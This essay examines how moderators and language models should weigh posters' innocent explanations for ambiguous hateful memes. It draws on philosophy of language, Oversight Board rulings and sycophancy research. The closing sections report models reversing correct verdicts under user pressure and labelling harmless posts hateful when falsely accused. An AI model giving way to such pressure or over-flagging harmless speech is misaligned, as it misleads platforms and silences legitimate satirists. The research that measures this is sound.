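Saul (2017), in *Racial Figleaves, the Shifting Boundaries of the Permissible*, defines a racial figleaf as something a speaker adds to an openly racist remark that makes the audience doubt whether the speaker is racist. A dog whistle, by contrast, hides the racist message itself. The classic example of a figleaf is "I'm not a racist, but…". When Donald Trump launched his presidential campaign by calling Mexican immigrants rapists, he added "And some, I assume, are good people."

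Other figleaves distance the speaker from the words. The broadcaster Glenn Beck told a Muslim congressman that he felt like saying "prove to me that you are not working with our enemies". Beck's defenders could reply that he had described a feeling and hadn't made the demand. In *Figleaves* (Oxford University Press, 2024), Saul adds the example of the British politician Enoch Powell, who attributed some of the worst racism in his "Rivers of Blood" speech to a constituent. People who spread conspiracy theories often insist that they are only asking questions.

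According to Saul, figleaves work because many white people think a racist must consciously despise every member of a group, so someone who admits an exception or has a Black friend doesn't seem racist to them. The figleaf only has to make some listeners unsure enough that they no longer feel they ought to object. Saul argues that after enough repetition the racist remark starts to sound like something a decent person might say, and speakers can drop the figleaf. Saul quotes several Trump supporters who defended the remark about Mexicans by pointing to its qualifications, so some people clearly do reason this way. We can't tell from the quotations how many people changed their standards as a result.

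Saul defines figleaves by their effect, so a sincere, true statement can be a figleaf. A poster may really have Black friends, but that is evidence only of the poster's good character and doesn't give the moderator a harmless reading of the meme.

Calling an explanation a figleaf also assumes that the moderator has already judged the meme. In *Racist and sexist figleaves*, Saul describes a figleaf as blocking an inference "that would otherwise be warranted". If the meme gave no good grounds for suspecting racism, the explanation corrects a misunderstanding.

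### What posters claim

Innocent explanations that do offer another reading come in several kinds, which call for different checks:

| Explanation | What the poster claims | What a moderator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Literal meaning | The words have only their ordinary meaning | Whether that meaning fits the picture and the conversation |
| Joke | The poster didn't mean it seriously | What the joke mocks, and how the audience took it |
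| Quotation or criticism | The hateful view is someone else's | The source, and whether the post shows disapproval |
| In-group use | The poster belongs to the group and uses the slur about themselves or with affection | How the poster and others in the conversation use the word |
| Coincidence | The poster didn't know the code, or chose the symbol for another reason | Whether the other reason is real, such as a year of birth |

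A claim to have been joking is the hardest innocent explanation to assess, because a person can joke and mean it. Camp calls this "kidding on the square", a phrase borrowed from the comedian Al Franken, and gives the example of President Nixon telling the reporter Helen Thomas to stop wearing trousers. Everyone laughed, but Nixon evidently did want her to wear a dress.

When a user defends a slur as in-group use, a moderator can rarely verify the user's ethnicity or sexuality and probably shouldn't demand proof. Meta allows in-group use of slurs only when the intention is clear, but it still makes mistakes. In one set of cases that the Oversight Board selected, Meta reversed all five removals.

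When people repeat a code after it has spread, their claim of coincidence is often true. The claim is also very easy to make, since nobody can produce evidence of not having known something.

### The argument from the speaker's authority

The argument for accepting an innocent explanation goes like this:

1. The content has a harmless reading.
2. Speakers know best what they meant.
3. This speaker offers the harmless reading.
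4. So the harmless reading should stand.

Camp objects in *Sounds of Silence* (2017), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, that almost any content has a harmless reading if remote ones count. If the remotest reinterpretation were enough to excuse the speaker, a hint would be a "get out of jail free" card. A defender of innocent explanations can reply that only reasonable readings count, and many ambiguous memes have a reasonable harmless reading.

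But Camp adds that speakers are still responsible if every reasonable reading of their words has the same objectionable consequence. If it's unclear whether a meme's poster is denying the Holocaust or laughing at its victims, the moderator doesn't need to find out which, because both are harmful.

Winokur (2022) reports in *Self-Knowledge and Interpersonal Reasoning* that many philosophers think people's knowledge of their own beliefs and similar attitudes is more secure than anyone else's. This view supports the claim that speakers know best what they meant. Saul objects that people are bad at recognising their own racial attitudes, partly because they strongly want not to be racist. Someone who has just said something racist may think of something reassuring and sincerely believe it. That is a good reason to distrust "I'm not a racist", but a weaker reason to distrust "I meant it as a joke",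 because people can be wrong about their prejudices and still know that they were joking.

However, this authority covers only the speaker's own intentions. A friend who says the poster was joking doesn't know directly what the poster intended, and neither does a reviewer who repeats the excuse in a case note. Posters also have no special authority over what a symbol means to other people.

A more serious objection is that speakers may lie about what they meant. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, whom Camp quotes, thinks that nobody can ever hold a speaker to a hint, because lies about private intentions "may be suspected, but cannot be refuted". Camp replies that American courts regularly do so, by asking how a reasonable person would have understood the words in context. An Illinois court held in 1894 that people who give others good reason to think they are serious can't excuse themselves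 by saying later that they were joking.

Context can also help the speaker. At a political rally, a man facing the draft said that if the army made him carry a rifle, the first person he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction for threatening the president, citing the conditional wording, the setting and the audience's laughter.

In another case, anti-abortion activists published posters in the style of "wanted" notices, with doctors' names and addresses. Each element might have been lawful on its own. But several abortion providers had been murdered in the previous three years, and such posters had become known as death threats, so the court held the activists liable. A hateful meme can also combine parts that are harmless on their own. These cases concern threats, and American law protects much hateful speech, so they show how to establish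 what a speaker meant but not which memes a platform should remove.

The best reply on the poster's behalf is that innocent people may have only their word to offer. Someone who never thought of the hateful reading had no reason to keep evidence against it. If moderators dismissed every explanation they couldn't verify, these people would have no defence.

It also seems unfair to punish people for a meaning they didn't intend. Saul gives the example of older people in some communities who say "I'm not a racist, but" before any comment about Black people, perhaps out of caution. An outsider may take the phrase as a sign of racism, even if the comment would not have raised suspicion without it.

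I think the argument fails as it stands, but only because its conclusion about what the speaker meant rests solely on what they say they meant.

 

A denial may be true or false, and the moderator has to estimate how likely each is.

### What the explanation does to the odds

Pinker and colleagues observe that the value of a suspicious remark as evidence depends on how many honest and dishonest drivers make it. The same is true of an innocent explanation. The rule for updating the odds that a post is hateful is

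new odds = old odds × (share of hateful posters who would offer the explanation ÷ share of innocent posters who would).

In an invented case, a moderator has 1,000 similar ambiguous memes and, before hearing from anyone, expects 40% to be hateful. If 60% of the hateful posters and 90% of the innocent ones would say they were joking, that explanation would come from 240 hateful posters and 540 innocent ones. The chance that a meme with this explanation is hateful therefore falls from 40% to about 31%.

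The moderator then looks at the accounts. Suppose that a record of earlier hateful posts is five times as common among hateful posters, with 50% of them having one against 10% of innocent posters:

| Memes | Hateful | Innocent | Share hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| The poster claims to have been joking | 240 | 540 | 31% |
| The poster claims this and has a record | 120 | 54 | 69% |

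In this example, the record affects the estimate much more than the explanation does, but the explanation still has some effect. Without it, the same record would have raised the estimate to 77%.

If both groups offer the explanation equally often, the estimate stays at 40%. This could easily happen on an appeal form, where claiming to have been joking takes one click. Meta lets users add such context to their appeals, but its counts of these claims don't show who is telling the truth, so they can't be used to calculate how often each group offers the explanation.

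An explanation can count against the poster. If 90% of hateful posters and only 60% of innocent ones offered it, the estimate would rise to 50%. Saul notes that denials of racism are very common among racists, so such shares may be realistic for some stock phrases. The shares can also change over time, because once hateful posters learn that moderators believe a certain excuse, more of them will use it and it will lose its value as evidence.

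Giving weight to explanations also disadvantages people who stay silent. In the original example, 160 hateful and 60 innocent posters say nothing, so a silent poster's meme has a 73% chance of being hateful. But people may be silent because they didn't see the notice, don't write the language well or have given up on appeals, so moderators should give silence less weight as evidence of hate.

Multiplying by five for the account record is correct only if, among posters who offer the explanation, such a record is still five times as common for hateful posters as for innocent ones. Practised trolls may be especially likely to have both a record and an excuse, which would make the record stronger evidence. Past moderation mistakes can make it weaker, because if a platform has wrongly removed a gay user's reclaimed slurs several times, those removals may look like a history of hate.

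Even if the 69% estimate is correct, 54 of the 174 posters with a record and an excuse are innocent. The probability of guilt is much higher in Peet's example of a rodeo attended by a thousand people, only ten of whom bought tickets. There is a 99% chance that any given person there sneaked in, yet most people think it would be wrong to convict someone on that basis alone. Peet's explanation is that blaming people requires knowledge, and a high probability doesn't amount to knowledge. It is still reasonable to take precautions, such as checking that person's ticket at the next rodeo.

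An account's record is better evidence than the rodeo statistic because it shows what this person has done. But the record covers other posts, and people with bad records sometimes post harmless memes. It therefore seems reasonable to send a post to a specialist or show it to fewer people even when the odds that it is hateful are too low to justify suspending the account for hate.

### Explanations that carry information

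An explanation is informative when a hateful poster would find it hard to fake. Someone who says they shared a racist meme to condemn it is more believable if they have posted against racism for years, because few racists would keep up that act just to share one meme. A disclaimer in the caption is weaker evidence because it is easy to add, and Saul points out that speakers can supply figleaves in advance.

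Other explanations can be checked. Mazzarella (2021), in *I didn't mean to suggest anything like that!*, argues that a denial leads hearers to reconstruct the speaker's context. This suggests that moderators can test an explanation by comparing the context it requires with the real one. If someone says the 88 in a picture is a racing car's number, the moderator can look for the car. If someone claims to be quoting a politician, the moderator can look for the speech.

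Camp describes a joke defence that fails this kind of test. In 2016 Trump publicly invited Russia to find Hillary Clinton's missing emails. He later said he had been joking in front of 25,000 people and that the media had cut out the laughter. In fact he had spoken at a small press conference, and nobody laughed. His evidence for the joke was therefore false, though he might still have made a joke that fell flat.

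It is also evidence when a poster's explanation changes. When Trump called President Obama the founder of ISIS, an interviewer suggested he only meant Obama had created the conditions for it. Trump insisted he meant it literally, then after further criticism said he was being sarcastic. A moderator should give little weight to an explanation the poster has already contradicted, though people sometimes also change their stories because they are frightened or confused.

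A bare "I was joking" or "I didn't know" is easy to say and hard to check. It may be true, and a moderator shouldn't treat it as a sign of guilt, but it should rarely change a decision by itself.

### Judging effect instead of intent

Some rules depend on how people would understand a post, whatever the poster meant. The Oversight Board took this approach in its *Knin cartoon decision*, advising Meta to make clear that its hate speech policy prohibits even implicit references to protected groups, if the reference "would be reasonably understood". Courts sometimes do the same. Camp mentions a Florida judge who was taken off a case for telling a joke, because the test was the joke's reasonable effect on one of the parties, not the judge's intent.

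 The appeal court disqualified the judge from hearing it.

Under a rule of this kind, a sincere statement about intention no longer settles whether a post should come down. An explanation in a private appeal can't change how the audience understood the meme, though it can alert the moderator to a meaning the audience would have recognised. Viewers see an explanation in the caption together with the picture, so it may turn a racist image into an obvious criticism of racism. But it may also make the image more acceptable without making it less racist. Saul argues that Trump's remark about "good people" had this kind of effect. The poster's record also matters less, because most viewers don't know it.

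Saul prefers to focus on effects, because arguments about someone's real attitudes never end and a figleaf can do harm even when the speaker is sincere. But people will then lose posts over meanings they had never heard of. American criminal law usually requires some awareness of the harm as well as the harm itself, although Camp notes that courts disagree about how much a threat requires. A platform could similarly remove a post because of its effect, but penalise the account only if there is good evidence that the poster knew what the post meant.

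## How platforms and the Oversight Board have ruled on innocent readings

Platforms rarely explain in public why they accepted or rejected a harmless reading, but Meta's Oversight Board publishes its reasons. Facebook, now Meta, announced the Board in 2018, and the Board chose its first cases in October 2020, according to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) puts its membership at 20. A panel of five prepares each decision, and a majority of the Board must approve it. Meta must follow the ruling on the post itself and respond to the Board's policy recommendations, but it can reject the recommendations.

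### Meta's rule on satire

Facebook's hate speech policy had an exception for humour until Facebook dropped it after a civil rights audit in July 2020. Facebook told the Board that it couldn't define what is funny in a way that worked at its scale. It kept a narrower exception for satire, which covered irony, exaggeration, mockery or absurdity used to expose or criticise people, behaviour or opinions, but didn't publish it. In 2021, after the Board had ruled on a satirical meme, Facebook agreed to publish the exception, as Gizmodo's *Facebook Will Clarify Its 'Satire Exception' for Moderating Content* reported.

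The published version of the satire exception protects a post only if the poster satirises the hateful elements, or attributes them to someone else, in order to mock or criticise them. A joke that repeats racist content without mocking or criticising it is not protected, even if it is funny. The exceptions for condemnation and self-reference also depend on the poster's purpose.

Meta told the Board in 2022, however, that it instructed its ordinary reviewers to apply the letter of the policy and not to evaluate intent, so that their decisions would be consistent. Specialised teams could consider intent, but only if a reviewer escalated the post to them, so a satirist depended on the reviewer noticing that the post might be satire.

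### Two buttons and a Turkish flag

In December 2020 a Facebook user in the United States posted a version of a well-known meme in which a sweating cartoon character has to choose between two buttons. The user had replaced the character's face with a Turkish flag. The buttons were labelled "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it." On the harmless reading, the meme mocks the Turkish government for denying the genocide while justifying it.

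A user in Sri Lanka reported the meme. One moderator judged it to be hate speech, while another thought it broke a rule against cruel and insensitive content. Facebook removed it under the cruel and insensitive content rule, then decided on appeal that the hate speech rule applied instead, without telling the user who had posted it. Facebook argued that the sweating character could reasonably be read as either condemning the two statements or embracing them.

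In the *"Two buttons" meme* decision (2021), a majority of the Oversight Board ordered Facebook to restore the meme. People normally use this format to point out a contradiction, and the flag in this meme shows whose contradiction it is. The user had also added a thinking-face emoji, which people often use sarcastically. The majority pointed out that removing the meme to protect Armenians would have suppressed a criticism made in their support. The meme's text is hateful on its own, but the picture makes it harmless. In the H-VLI test, models often wrongly labeled memes of this kind as hateful.

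The minority agreed that satire is often ambiguous but argued that its target should be clear. They thought viewers couldn't be sure whether this meme attacked the Turkish government or Armenians, and that users should make their intention explicit when their satire isn't obvious. The majority replied that satire loses some of its effect if people have to announce it.

The user explained the meme poorly, mentioning "the irony of a particular historical event" and complaining that humour is subjective. The minority held the failure to explain the joke properly against the user, but the majority relied on the meme and its historical background instead. Someone can evidently make a legitimate satirical point and still defend it badly, which is a good reason not to decide appeals on the quality of the explanation.

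### The rats of Knin

Knin is a Croatian town that became the capital of a breakaway Serb state during the war of the early 1990s. Croatian forces retook it in 1995 in Operation Storm, which reportedly led to the displacement, execution and disappearance of Serb civilians. Some Serbs fled on tractors, and people still use tractors to taunt them.

The Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* decision (2022) concerns a video that a Croatian Facebook page posted in December 2021. The video is a Disney cartoon of the Pied Piper with a new voiceover, in which the rats have overrun Knin instead of Hamelin and want a "pure rat country". A piper from Čavoglave, the home village of a singer whose band is known for an anti-Serb song, lures them into a tractor. The rats disappear forever, and everyone else lives happily ever after. The video never names Serbs, so a reviewer could treat it as a fairy tale about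 rats.

Users reported the video 397 times. Around 40 human reviews, all by Croatian speakers, found no violation, and no reviewer escalated the video. After enough of these decisions, Meta's software began rejecting new reports automatically. Once the Board took up the case, Meta first decided that the video broke the spirit of the policy but not its letter, and later that it broke both.

The Board ruled that an attack on a group is still an attack when the poster only alludes to the group. The town, the piper's village, the songs and the tractor made it clear that the rats were Serbs. The comments confirmed that viewers had understood this. One commenter asked whether the page had thought about the damage it was doing to Croats who live in Serbia, which suggests that the commenter took the rats to be Serbs.

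The page's administrators never offered an innocent explanation. One told the Board only that they were involved as a business associate. The Board concluded that reviewers had consistently thought the policy required an explicit comparison between Serbs and rats. That seems likely, because so many Croatian speakers are unlikely to have all missed the references. But the conclusion is hard to check, because Meta says it doesn't require its ordinary reviewers to record why they leave a post up.

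A language model given the same policy in its prompt could make the same mistake. So could a model trained on reviewers' past decisions, since this one video would have added about 40 wrong examples to its training data.

### Curtains that hang themselves

In April 2023 a Facebook user in Poland posted a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag, with a joke about "curtains that hang themselves". Above the joke were the words "spring cleaning" and a heart. The pun would be harmless with an ordinary curtain, but with the flag's colours it celebrates suicide among transgender people.

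According to the Oversight Board's *Post in Polish targeting trans people* decision (2024), 11 users reported the post 12 times. Meta's software closed 10 of the reports. It gave the first hate speech report low priority because it scored the post low for severity and reach, then treated later ones as duplicates. Human reviewers saw the other two reports, which came under the policy on suicide and self-injury, and found no violation. Merging duplicate reports saves work, but it also means that a mistake on the first report affects all the later ones.

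Meta told the Board that the reviewers had applied its internal guidelines strictly. Those guidelines treated an attack on a flag alone as an attack on a concept, which Meta allows. This gave the post a second harmless reading, as criticism of an idea, which Meta abandoned after noticing that concepts "cannot hang themselves". The joke only works if it is about people, so the harmless reading does not explain the main part of the post.

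The Board agreed, and found further evidence in the user's profile, which contained the statement "I am a transphobe". It listed five signs that Meta had missed:

- the pun about hanging
- the words "spring cleaning"
- the profile
- the number of reports and appeals
- how high that number was for a post that so few people had seen

The profile made this case unusually easy, because few people who post coded hate describe themselves so openly. It also broke Meta's rule against declaring intolerance of a protected group. But the Board thought the picture and text broke the rules on their own. The experts it consulted didn't consider curtains an established code for transgender people, so a glossary wouldn't have helped a reviewer. The Board used the term "malign creativity" for such new coded images and phrases, which posters often defend as humour.

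Meta also disabled the account, because it had several earlier violations.

### A parody without a target

The Oversight Board's *Holocaust Denial* (2024) concerns a poster who claimed to have been joking. In September 2020, an Instagram user with about 10,000 followers posted a picture of Squidward, a character from the children's cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. A speech bubble contained "fun facts" about the Holocaust that repeated familiar false claims about the number of victims and the crematoria at Auschwitz.

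Meta didn't explicitly ban Holocaust denial until the following month. Users reported the post six times between 2020 and 2023. Software handled four of the reports and left the post up. Human reviewers handled the other two, one of which came in May 2023, after the ban, and found no violation either time. The person who made the May 2023 report appealed, and software closed the appeal under a rule that Meta had introduced to reduce reviewers' workload during the COVID-19 pandemic.

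Meta removed the post after the Board selected the case. The poster then told the Board that they were an "LGBT comedian" who parodied alt-right beliefs.

The Board found nothing in the post to support this. The post had none of the exaggeration typical of satire, and it repeated deniers' usual claims in a format that deniers often use. The hashtags seemed intended to attract more viewers. When other users criticised the post, the poster insisted in the comments that the claims were "real history".

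The poster's comment is the best evidence that the post was sincere, though a parodist might also stay in character when challenged. The post's resemblance to real Holocaust denial is weaker evidence, because a parody has to resemble its original. But the Board didn't need to know whether the poster was sincere, because Meta protects satire that mocks hateful claims, and viewers of this post saw the claims without any mockery.

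This need not conflict with the ruling on the Turkish flag meme, where the majority refused to make satirists announce their intentions. Unlike the Squidward meme, that meme used the flag to identify its target and the two buttons to show what was wrong with the target's position.

A minority of the Board thought Meta hadn't shown that its ban on Holocaust denial was justified. The Future of Free Speech Project argued in a public comment that Meta should remove Holocaust denial only when it directly incites violence. Under that standard, a claim of parody would usually be irrelevant, because even a sincere version of the meme could stay up.

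### What the Board used as evidence

The posters' stated purposes had little influence on these rulings. The Board restored one meme despite the poster's poor explanation, and it rejected another poster's explanation because the post contradicted it. These rulings fit the objection to the argument from the speaker's authority, which is that a speaker's claim about intention can't settle the matter by itself.

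Historical knowledge mattered more. A reviewer needs to know Turkey's position on the genocide to understand the two buttons, and about Operation Storm to understand why the rats leave in a tractor. After the Turkish case, the Board asked Facebook to give moderators access to its local teams and enough time to consult them. A general language model probably knows about Operation Storm, but it would still have to connect it with a Disney cartoon.

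User reports are harder to interpret. The Knin video had more than 380,000 views and 397 reports, or about one report per thousand views. The Squidward post had fewer than 500 views and six reports, or at least 12 per thousand. The Knin video would therefore rank first by number of reports, but the Squidward post would rank first by rate. Satire gets reported too, as the Turkish flag meme was, and an organised group could easily report a satirist hundreds of times. A high report rate is therefore a good reason to have a specialist review a post, but it doesn't justify removal by itself.

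Comments are useful because they show how the audience understood a post. They can mislead too, since people often miss satire.

The Board picks which cases it hears, so these four can't show how often Meta makes such mistakes. In all three cases about hateful posts, Meta conceded its error before the Board ruled.

### More speech and fewer mistakes

In January 2025, a year after the rulings on the curtains and Squidward, Meta loosened its rules. Gizmodo's *Meta's Oversight Board Is Worried Meta's New Policies Will Harm Human Rights* reports that Meta lifted restrictions on subjects such as immigration and replaced outside fact-checkers with notes written by users. Meta said the change was a push for "more speech and fewer mistakes". *Instagram's Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts Meta's argument that moderation had gone "too far" and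 censored too much harmless content.

According to the Nexus Project's *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* (2026), Meta has almost entirely stopped removing bigotry pre-emptively on Instagram, and no longer demotes posts merely because its systems suspect a violation. Meta's claim that it finds most violating content before anyone reports it can still be true, because that claim covers every kind of violation, including spam and scams.

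Meta had a problem with wrongful removals. It had taken down a meme that criticised genocide denial, and even if most of the millions of hate speech appeals it received in February 2024 were unjustified, many people still had valid ones. Software that removes posts before anyone complains will also remove jokes that nobody in the audience minded.

But waiting for reports wouldn't have prevented the mistakes in these four cases. Facebook removed the Turkish flag meme after a user reported it. Users reported the other three posts 415 times in total, and Meta left them up until the Board stepped in. A platform that relies more on reports has to get better at judging reported posts.

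A change like this would likely reduce removals whether or not Meta's reasoning was right. A lower total could mean fewer mistakes, more hate left up, or both. To find out, someone would have to check samples of the posts Meta removed and the posts it left up. Meta wasn't equipped to do this for Holocaust denial in 2024. It had no accuracy data to give the Board, and its reviewers could label a violating post only as hate speech, without recording which kind.

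In April 2025, the Board criticised the policy change as "hastily announced", according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board criticizes company's 'hastily announced' hate speech policy changes*. It asked Meta to assess the change's effects on human rights. But it agreed with Meta's decision to leave up two videos that users had reported for hate speech, one of a woman confronting a trans woman in a bathroom and the other of a trans athlete winning a race. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, said in an interview for the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address 'human rights impact'* that the Board doesn't want to censor content.

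### Instagram in late 2026

The Nexus Project, which researches antisemitism, tested Instagram with a new account that followed only Instagram's official account. Its researchers searched for "synagogue" and watched a few of the suggested videos. In less than an hour, antisemitic content filled nearly the whole feed. When they reported videos, Instagram quickly replied that the content didn't break its rules.

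Meta said the report contained "factual inaccuracies and misrepresentations" and that hateful material had no place on its platforms. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account*, then ran a similar test, searching for neutral terms such as "rabbi" and "Judaism". Antisemitic conspiracy theories appeared in the home feed within 20 minutes, although the account had not liked or followed anything.

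The two tests are good evidence that Instagram can fill a new user's feed with antisemitism very quickly. They are weaker evidence of what a typical user sees, because the Nexus researchers watched some of the suggested videos, and Harrison Dupré opened antisemitic posts and looked through the accounts that shared them. A recommendation system may well treat this behaviour as interest. Neither test includes a comparison from before January 2025, so they also can't show how much of the problem is due to the new policy.

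Some posts that Nexus describes have a ready innocent explanation. A creator may talk about raw milk while showing antisemitic pictures, or present an accusation against Jews as a question for debate. Other creators keep a post vague and let commenters state what it implies.

Nexus suggests checking which comments the creator has pinned or hearted. These choices are better evidence of the creator's intention than the comments alone. The comments on the Knin video showed what viewers thought it meant, but a creator who pins an antisemitic comment has chosen to show that reading to other viewers. The creator may have an innocent reason, such as ridiculing the comment, but would then probably have replied to it.

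### The inquiry into language models

On October 1, 2026, the Oversight Board announced research into how companies should use language models for moderation. It asked the public how the models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when they should pass a post to a person, how appeals should work, and how outsiders could audit the results. It also asked for research on images and video. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system, so it may know things that outside researchers don't. It has not yet published its report.

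Aswad and colleagues, writing for the Board earlier in the year, had called for regular audits based on how the models perform. They were also uneasy about using models to decide what people can say when human rights might not be central to the models' design.

CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, sent the Board a submission in October. It welcomes the models' ability to review more content and leave the harder cases to people, but warns that coded language, humour and disclaimers can make hateful content look benign. One example is an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, whose caption uses the juice-box emoji as code for Jews. CyberWell also wants companies to check comments, usernames and audio, and to apply the same rules to accounts with large followings.

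ECNL's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025) takes a civil liberties perspective, focusing on the harm that moderation by language models can do to civil society groups and democratic debate. ECNL considers human moderators vital for understanding context, but acknowledges that their work is expensive and often psychologically harmful. In a related paper on freedom of expression, ECNL (2025) argues that companies should base moderation on international human rights, partly because these include a right to a remedy.

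CyberWell and ECNL agree that context is essential, but CyberWell worries about hateful posts staying up, while ECNL worries about satire being removed. ECNL's right to a remedy implies that a satirist should be able to explain a joke to someone who can restore the post. CyberWell's warning about humour and disclaimers applies to that explanation, since a hateful poster can offer the same one.

In 2021 the Board asked Facebook to prioritize appeals for human review when users say their post was satire or condemnation. Meta is now shifting much of its human review to language models, and the Board's new questions don't directly address how much weight a model should give a poster's explanation.

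## Do models accept innocent explanations too readily?

A moderation model may accept an innocent explanation because the explanation is good, or because of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to side with the user whether or not the user is right. There seems to be no published test in which posters explain their own memes to a model, so the evidence has to come from experiments that partly resemble this situation.

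In the usual experiment, researchers ask a model a question, object to its answer and ask again. The flip rate is the share of initially correct judgments that the model then reverses. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls such a reversal regressive sycophancy, and a change from a wrong answer to a right one progressive sycophancy. A moderator wants a model that readily corrects its wrong judgments but rarely abandons right ones, so a test has to count changes in both directions.

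### How easily models change their answers

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, asked eight models multiple-choice questions on medicine, logic, common sense and academic subjects. They then confronted each model with a different answer, taken from another model. In about half of the cases, the first model had been right. The percentages are averages over the eight models:

| How the model met the other answer | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
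|---|---|---|
| The answer alone, in a neutral tone | 16% | 32% |
| The answer with full reasoning, in a neutral tone | 45% | 66% |
| A flat, informal assertion of the answer | 76% | 93% |
| Both answers side by side, with the model as judge | 31% | 56% |

A blunt assertion with no reasons changed more answers than a full argument did. The models corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones, so the objections made them more accurate overall. But that depends on how often the objections are right. Suppose people appeal against 100 decisions, of which 80 were correct. At the rates for a blunt assertion, a model would reverse 61 of the correct decisions and fix 19 of the 20 wrong ones. At the rates for side-by-side judging, it would reverse 25 correct decisions and fix 11 wrong ones. The 80 is invented and the rates come from exam questions, but a model can lose accuracy by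 changing its decisions in response to objections that are mostly mistaken.

Seven of the eight models were persuaded less often when they judged both answers together than when a user raised the same argument as an objection. GPT-4.1 (2025) abandoned 23.5% of its correct answers when a user objected with a full argument, but 13.4% when it judged the two answers together. Platforms could therefore give the model the hateful and harmless readings together, instead of letting the poster reply to its verdict.

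Models sometimes change their answers merely because someone asks again. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, therefore repeated each conversation without the objection and subtracted:

effect of an objection = flip rate with the objection − flip rate without it.

A flip in this formula is any change of verdict, right or wrong. The study tested eleven models, including several from 2026, on 240 short moral dilemmas. When a user voiced the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5-mini (2025) moved by 38.1 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) by 25.5, but Claude Opus 5 (2026) didn't move. When the user questioned the answer without offering an opinion, GPT-5-mini moved by 4.7 points and Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) by 21.7. How the models ranked on one kind of objection was almost unrelated to how they ranked on the other. A model that ignores a complaint about a removal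 might therefore still give way to a poster who asserts that the meme is harmless.

Objections had the most effect on close calls. An opposing opinion moved a model about 40 points more on dilemmas where its repeated answers had been divided than on those where they had all agreed. This matters for memes because people offer innocent explanations mainly for ambiguous ones. The pattern isn't necessarily a fault, since a sensible judge also changes their mind more easily about a close call.

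*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports a more worrying result for smaller open models. When an objection named an alternative answer, most models that had been through assistant training gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Before that training, the models rarely gave up their answers in conversation. The two teams used different models and tasks, so both results may be right.

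In longer conversations, even the newest models often give in to pressure from users. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user press eight models over five messages. The share of conversations with a sycophantic reply ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with GPT-6 Astra at 27.4% (all 2026). The team preferred scenarios on which another model had already failed, so these rates don't represent everyday use. But 94% of the failures came after the model's first reply, which suggests that an appeal by chat would be riskier than a form people fill in once.

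An instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's rate to 3.1% and Gemini's to 7.4%. It also made the replies colder, and GPT-6 Astra's rate of failing to respond properly to the user's feelings rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A little coldness is acceptable in a moderation model. Ignoring good evidence would be a worse side effect, but the judge in this test never recorded that failure for any model.

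### When a reviewer argues for the wrong label

*Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) provides the closest measurement for hate speech. Models labeled posts as hateful or normal, then saw a fabricated comment in which a human reviewer supported the wrong label. The reviewer defended hateful posts as harmless, as an innocent explanation does, and accused harmless posts of being hateful. Some comments only disagreed, while others added an argument about the particular post, a different standard for what counts as hateful, or both.

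The posts came from two collections, the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which contains social-media posts about stereotypes, and the Implicit Hate Corpus, which concentrates on indirect hate. The table gives the accuracy on the Implicit Hate Corpus, with "full comment" meaning one with both an argument and a changed standard:

| Model | Hateful: no comment | Hateful: bare disagreement | Hateful: full comment | Harmless: no comment | Harmless: bare disagreement | Harmless: full comment |
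|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | 75.7% | 73.7% | 60.5% | 76.8% | 62.8% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 (2025) | 86.0% | 75.2% | 60.7% | 66.9% | 23.4% | 24.0% |
| Claude 4.5 (2025) | 71.9% | 35.6% | 20.4% | 77.6% | 9.3% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 93.6% | 83.3% | 57.0% | 35.8% | 10.9% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B (2026) | 72.8% | 72.4% | 69.9% | 70.6% | 55.7% | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 88.2% | 21.0% | 0.7% | 45.3% | 14.8% | 2.9% |

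On the Social Bias Inference Corpus, comments that disagreed without giving a reason lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy on hateful posts only slightly, from 77.7% to 74.9%, but lowered Gemini 2.5's accuracy on harmless posts from 80.2% to 47.2%. The two models were about equally accurate overall before the comments, so a good score on an ordinary test doesn't show that a model will keep its answers when someone disagrees.

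False accusations generally misled the models more than false excuses did. For the four models in Lu and colleagues' main comparison (GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4), the full comment lowered accuracy on the Implicit Hate Corpus by an average of 69.7% on harmless posts and 23.1% on hateful ones. These are relative falls, which look larger when a model's initial accuracy is low, as Qwen3-8B's was on harmless posts. In percentage points, accuracy fell by an average of 41 on harmless posts and 20 on hateful ones, which is about a twofold difference rather than a threefold one.

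One possible reason is that models treat "hateful" as the safer answer. Another is that the harmless posts in these collections often discuss the same groups as the hateful ones, which makes an accusation easy to believe. The quality of the reviewers' arguments can't be the whole explanation, because the imbalance also appeared when reviewers disagreed without giving an argument.

Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern. On the Social Bias Inference Corpus, disagreement without a reason reduced its accuracy from 75.1% to 12.8% on hateful posts and from 70.9% to 35.5% on harmless ones. Its answers may be unusually easy to change. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), objections without any content changed 38.6% of its answers to questions it could demonstrably answer correctly, compared with 10.7% for Mistral 7B and 0.8% for Gemma 2 9B. The Gemma figure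 is based on very few usable examples.

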